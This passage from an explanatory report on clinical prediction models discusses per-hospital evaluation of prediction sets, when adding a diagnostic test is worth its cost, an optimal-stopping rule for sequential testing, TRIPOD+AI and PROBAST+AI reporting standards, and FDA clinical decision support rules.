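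When they pooled the test patients, separate cut-offs reduced this gap in all six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points (median 1.9). They then calculated the gap within each eICU hospital and averaged the results.

| Model, eICU | Reduction in gap, hospitals pooled | Reduction in gap, average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 points | 0.45 points |
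| Neural network | 1.17 points | 0.04 points |
| XGBoost | 0.34 points | −0.23 points |

Most of the benefit disappeared, and the separate cut-offs made the gap slightly wider for XGBoost. Both XGBoost figures could be due to chance. The gains remained in MIMIC-IV, but each test there used only one care unit, so there was nothing to pool.

Errors in opposite directions explain most of the loss for logistic regression and the neural network. If the sets are right for 95% of untested patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%, although both hospitals are five points off. The loss for XGBoost came from weighting. A pooled figure for untested patients depends mostly on the hospitals with many of them, so it can look good even if the method does badly at hospitals with few.

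Evaluators should therefore report results for each hospital, and within each hospital for patients with and without the test. They should also report results separately for patients who had the outcome. With separate cut-offs, the XGBoost sets in eICU included the actual outcome for 89.5% of all patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so software that nearly always lists only survival can come close to a 90% target. Adjusting the cut-offs for both predicted risk and outcome raised this to 90.8% for patients who died, but the sets then listed both outcomes for 64% of patients, which doesn't help a doctor predict whether those patients will survive.

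Grouping patients by whether they had a particular test may not be the best choice either. When the researchers checked the groups defined by every eligible measurement, cut-offs based on predicted risk came closer to the target. For XGBoost in eICU, the largest gap from the target was 2.0 points with risk groups and 11.6 points with groups based on the chosen measurement. However, only grouping by the measurement comes with a guarantee for patients who lack it, and that guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those used to set the cut-offs.

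### When is it worth starting to measure?

A health system can also introduce the test at hospitals that lack it. In the ten-hospital example, this would raise the total from 510 to 600 true positives, provided that the full model works as well at the six hospitals without the test as at the other four. The gain of 90 would require 6,000 tests, or about 67 for each additional true positive. If the reduced model is miscalibrated and the six hospitals would otherwise provide usual care, the gain is 240, or one for every 25 tests.

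Testing everybody is often wasteful, because for many patients no plausible result would change the decision. The six hospitals could use the reduced model first and order the test only for patients near the threshold, as in two-stage cardiovascular screening. If the result could change treatment for only 1,500 of the 6,000 patients, testing just those patients would produce the whole gain of 90, or about one for every 17 tests.

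Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. At each stage, a doctor can act on the current risk or pay for another test. If V is the lowest expected loss from a given stage onward, then

V now = the smaller of (expected loss from acting now) and (cost of next test + expected V after it)

The doctor should order the test only if it is expected to reduce the loss from wrong decisions by enough to justify the money and staff time it takes and any delay or discomfort it causes.

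Foo and Chang applied the rule to four public datasets, using losses averaged across patients. An unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1, and a missed case counts as 5, or as 10 if the case is a death in intensive care. The table shows the average loss per patient plus the cost of all tests up to that stage, so lower values are better.

| Outcome | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Best stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
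| Breast cancer | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.116 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 0.486 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.478 | 1 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.918 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 3 |

For heart disease, the stages are a resting examination, an exercise test, and imaging or invasive tests. The last stage raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.898, but it reduced the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008, less than the added cost of 0.04, so the higher AUROC alone would not justify buying the equipment. The recommendation stayed the same for 88% of patients, and some of the changes were for the worse, since the model missed slightly more cases.

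A reduction in loss divided by the weight of a missed case gives the gain in net benefit. The exercise test adds about 0.012 per patient, or one true positive for every 81 patients tested. The last stage adds 0.0016, or one for every 625.

These results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to practice. Foo and Chang chose the test costs for illustration, and the heart disease data cover only 303 people. For diabetes, the second stage adds family history and number of pregnancies to glucose, BMI and age. It scored 0.001 below the best stage, so a slightly lower cost would have made it the best.

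The intensive care result is even weaker. The model first uses vital signs, then adds laboratory tests, then basic facts such as age and sex. Foo and Chang conclude that laboratory tests add little to vital signs, while the basic facts make a large difference. However, only 8.6% of the patients died, so treating nobody would have had a loss of 10 × 0.086 = 0.86, lower than the model's loss at either of the first two stages. At those stages, the model flagged almost everyone as high risk. The average predicted risk at the first stage was about 44%, judging by how far the predictions lay from the threshold, or roughly five times the actual death rate. Miscalibration can make a useful test look worthless, so a hospital should recalibrate the model before deciding whether a test is worth paying for.

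### What reporting standards ask about unavailable predictors

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for papers on prediction models, replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Developers who follow it are expected to describe how users should assess and handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs when the model is in use, whether users will have to work with the inputs themselves, and how much expertise they will need.

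These requirements apply only to papers that develop a model. A team that tests an existing model at a new hospital must report how it handled missing data in its own study and whether the predictors differed from those in the development data. It does not have to say what the hospital should do when a predictor is unavailable. Under the checklist, researchers must report differences in performance between hospitals only if they examined them, so these results are optional in practice.

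Few developers follow the advice on unavailable inputs. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* found that only 3 of 30 studies described how to handle poor or missing data in practice. In *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, none of the studies met all the checklist's criteria on usability.

A developer can also satisfy the checklist without helping the hospital. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* states clearly that its online calculator returns an error if any of the eight predictors is missing, so a clinic that lacks even one cannot use it.

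PROBAST+AI replaced the 2019 PROBAST in March 2025. Its question about whether predictors were available at the time of intended use applies to both model development and evaluation. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* rated 90% of evaluations at high risk of bias, partly because of how they handled missing data, but rated concern about applicability as low for more than 80%. The applicability ratings are about the reviewers' own question and do not show that a rural clinic could collect the predictors.

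### What American device rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains four conditions that together exempt software for health professionals. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions come from a federal statute.

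Dropping a predictor could therefore change a model's legal status. For example, a full model that analyses a CT scan directly is a device, but a reduced model that uses only age, symptoms and blood pressure might be exempt.

Models for emergencies are less likely to qualify for the exemption. The FDA's position is that software for time-critical decisions may not give a professional the chance to review its reasoning, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The agency has not said which decisions count as time-critical, so developers of triage and sepsis models cannot be sure whether their models are exempt. According to a summary in the National Law Review, exempt software should describe its inputs, their quality, its validation and its limitations. A developer who follows that advice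 has good reason to explain what happens when an input is missing.

If the software does count as a device, its manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change it after it reaches the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The exception is a change set out in a plan that the FDA has already authorised. A manufacturer that expects some hospitals to lack a test could try to include a reduced version of the model, or local recalibration, in such a plan.

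The rules on monitoring devices after sale are still unsettled. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to check how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them. The FDA also plans to finalise guidance on managing these devices over their lifetime.
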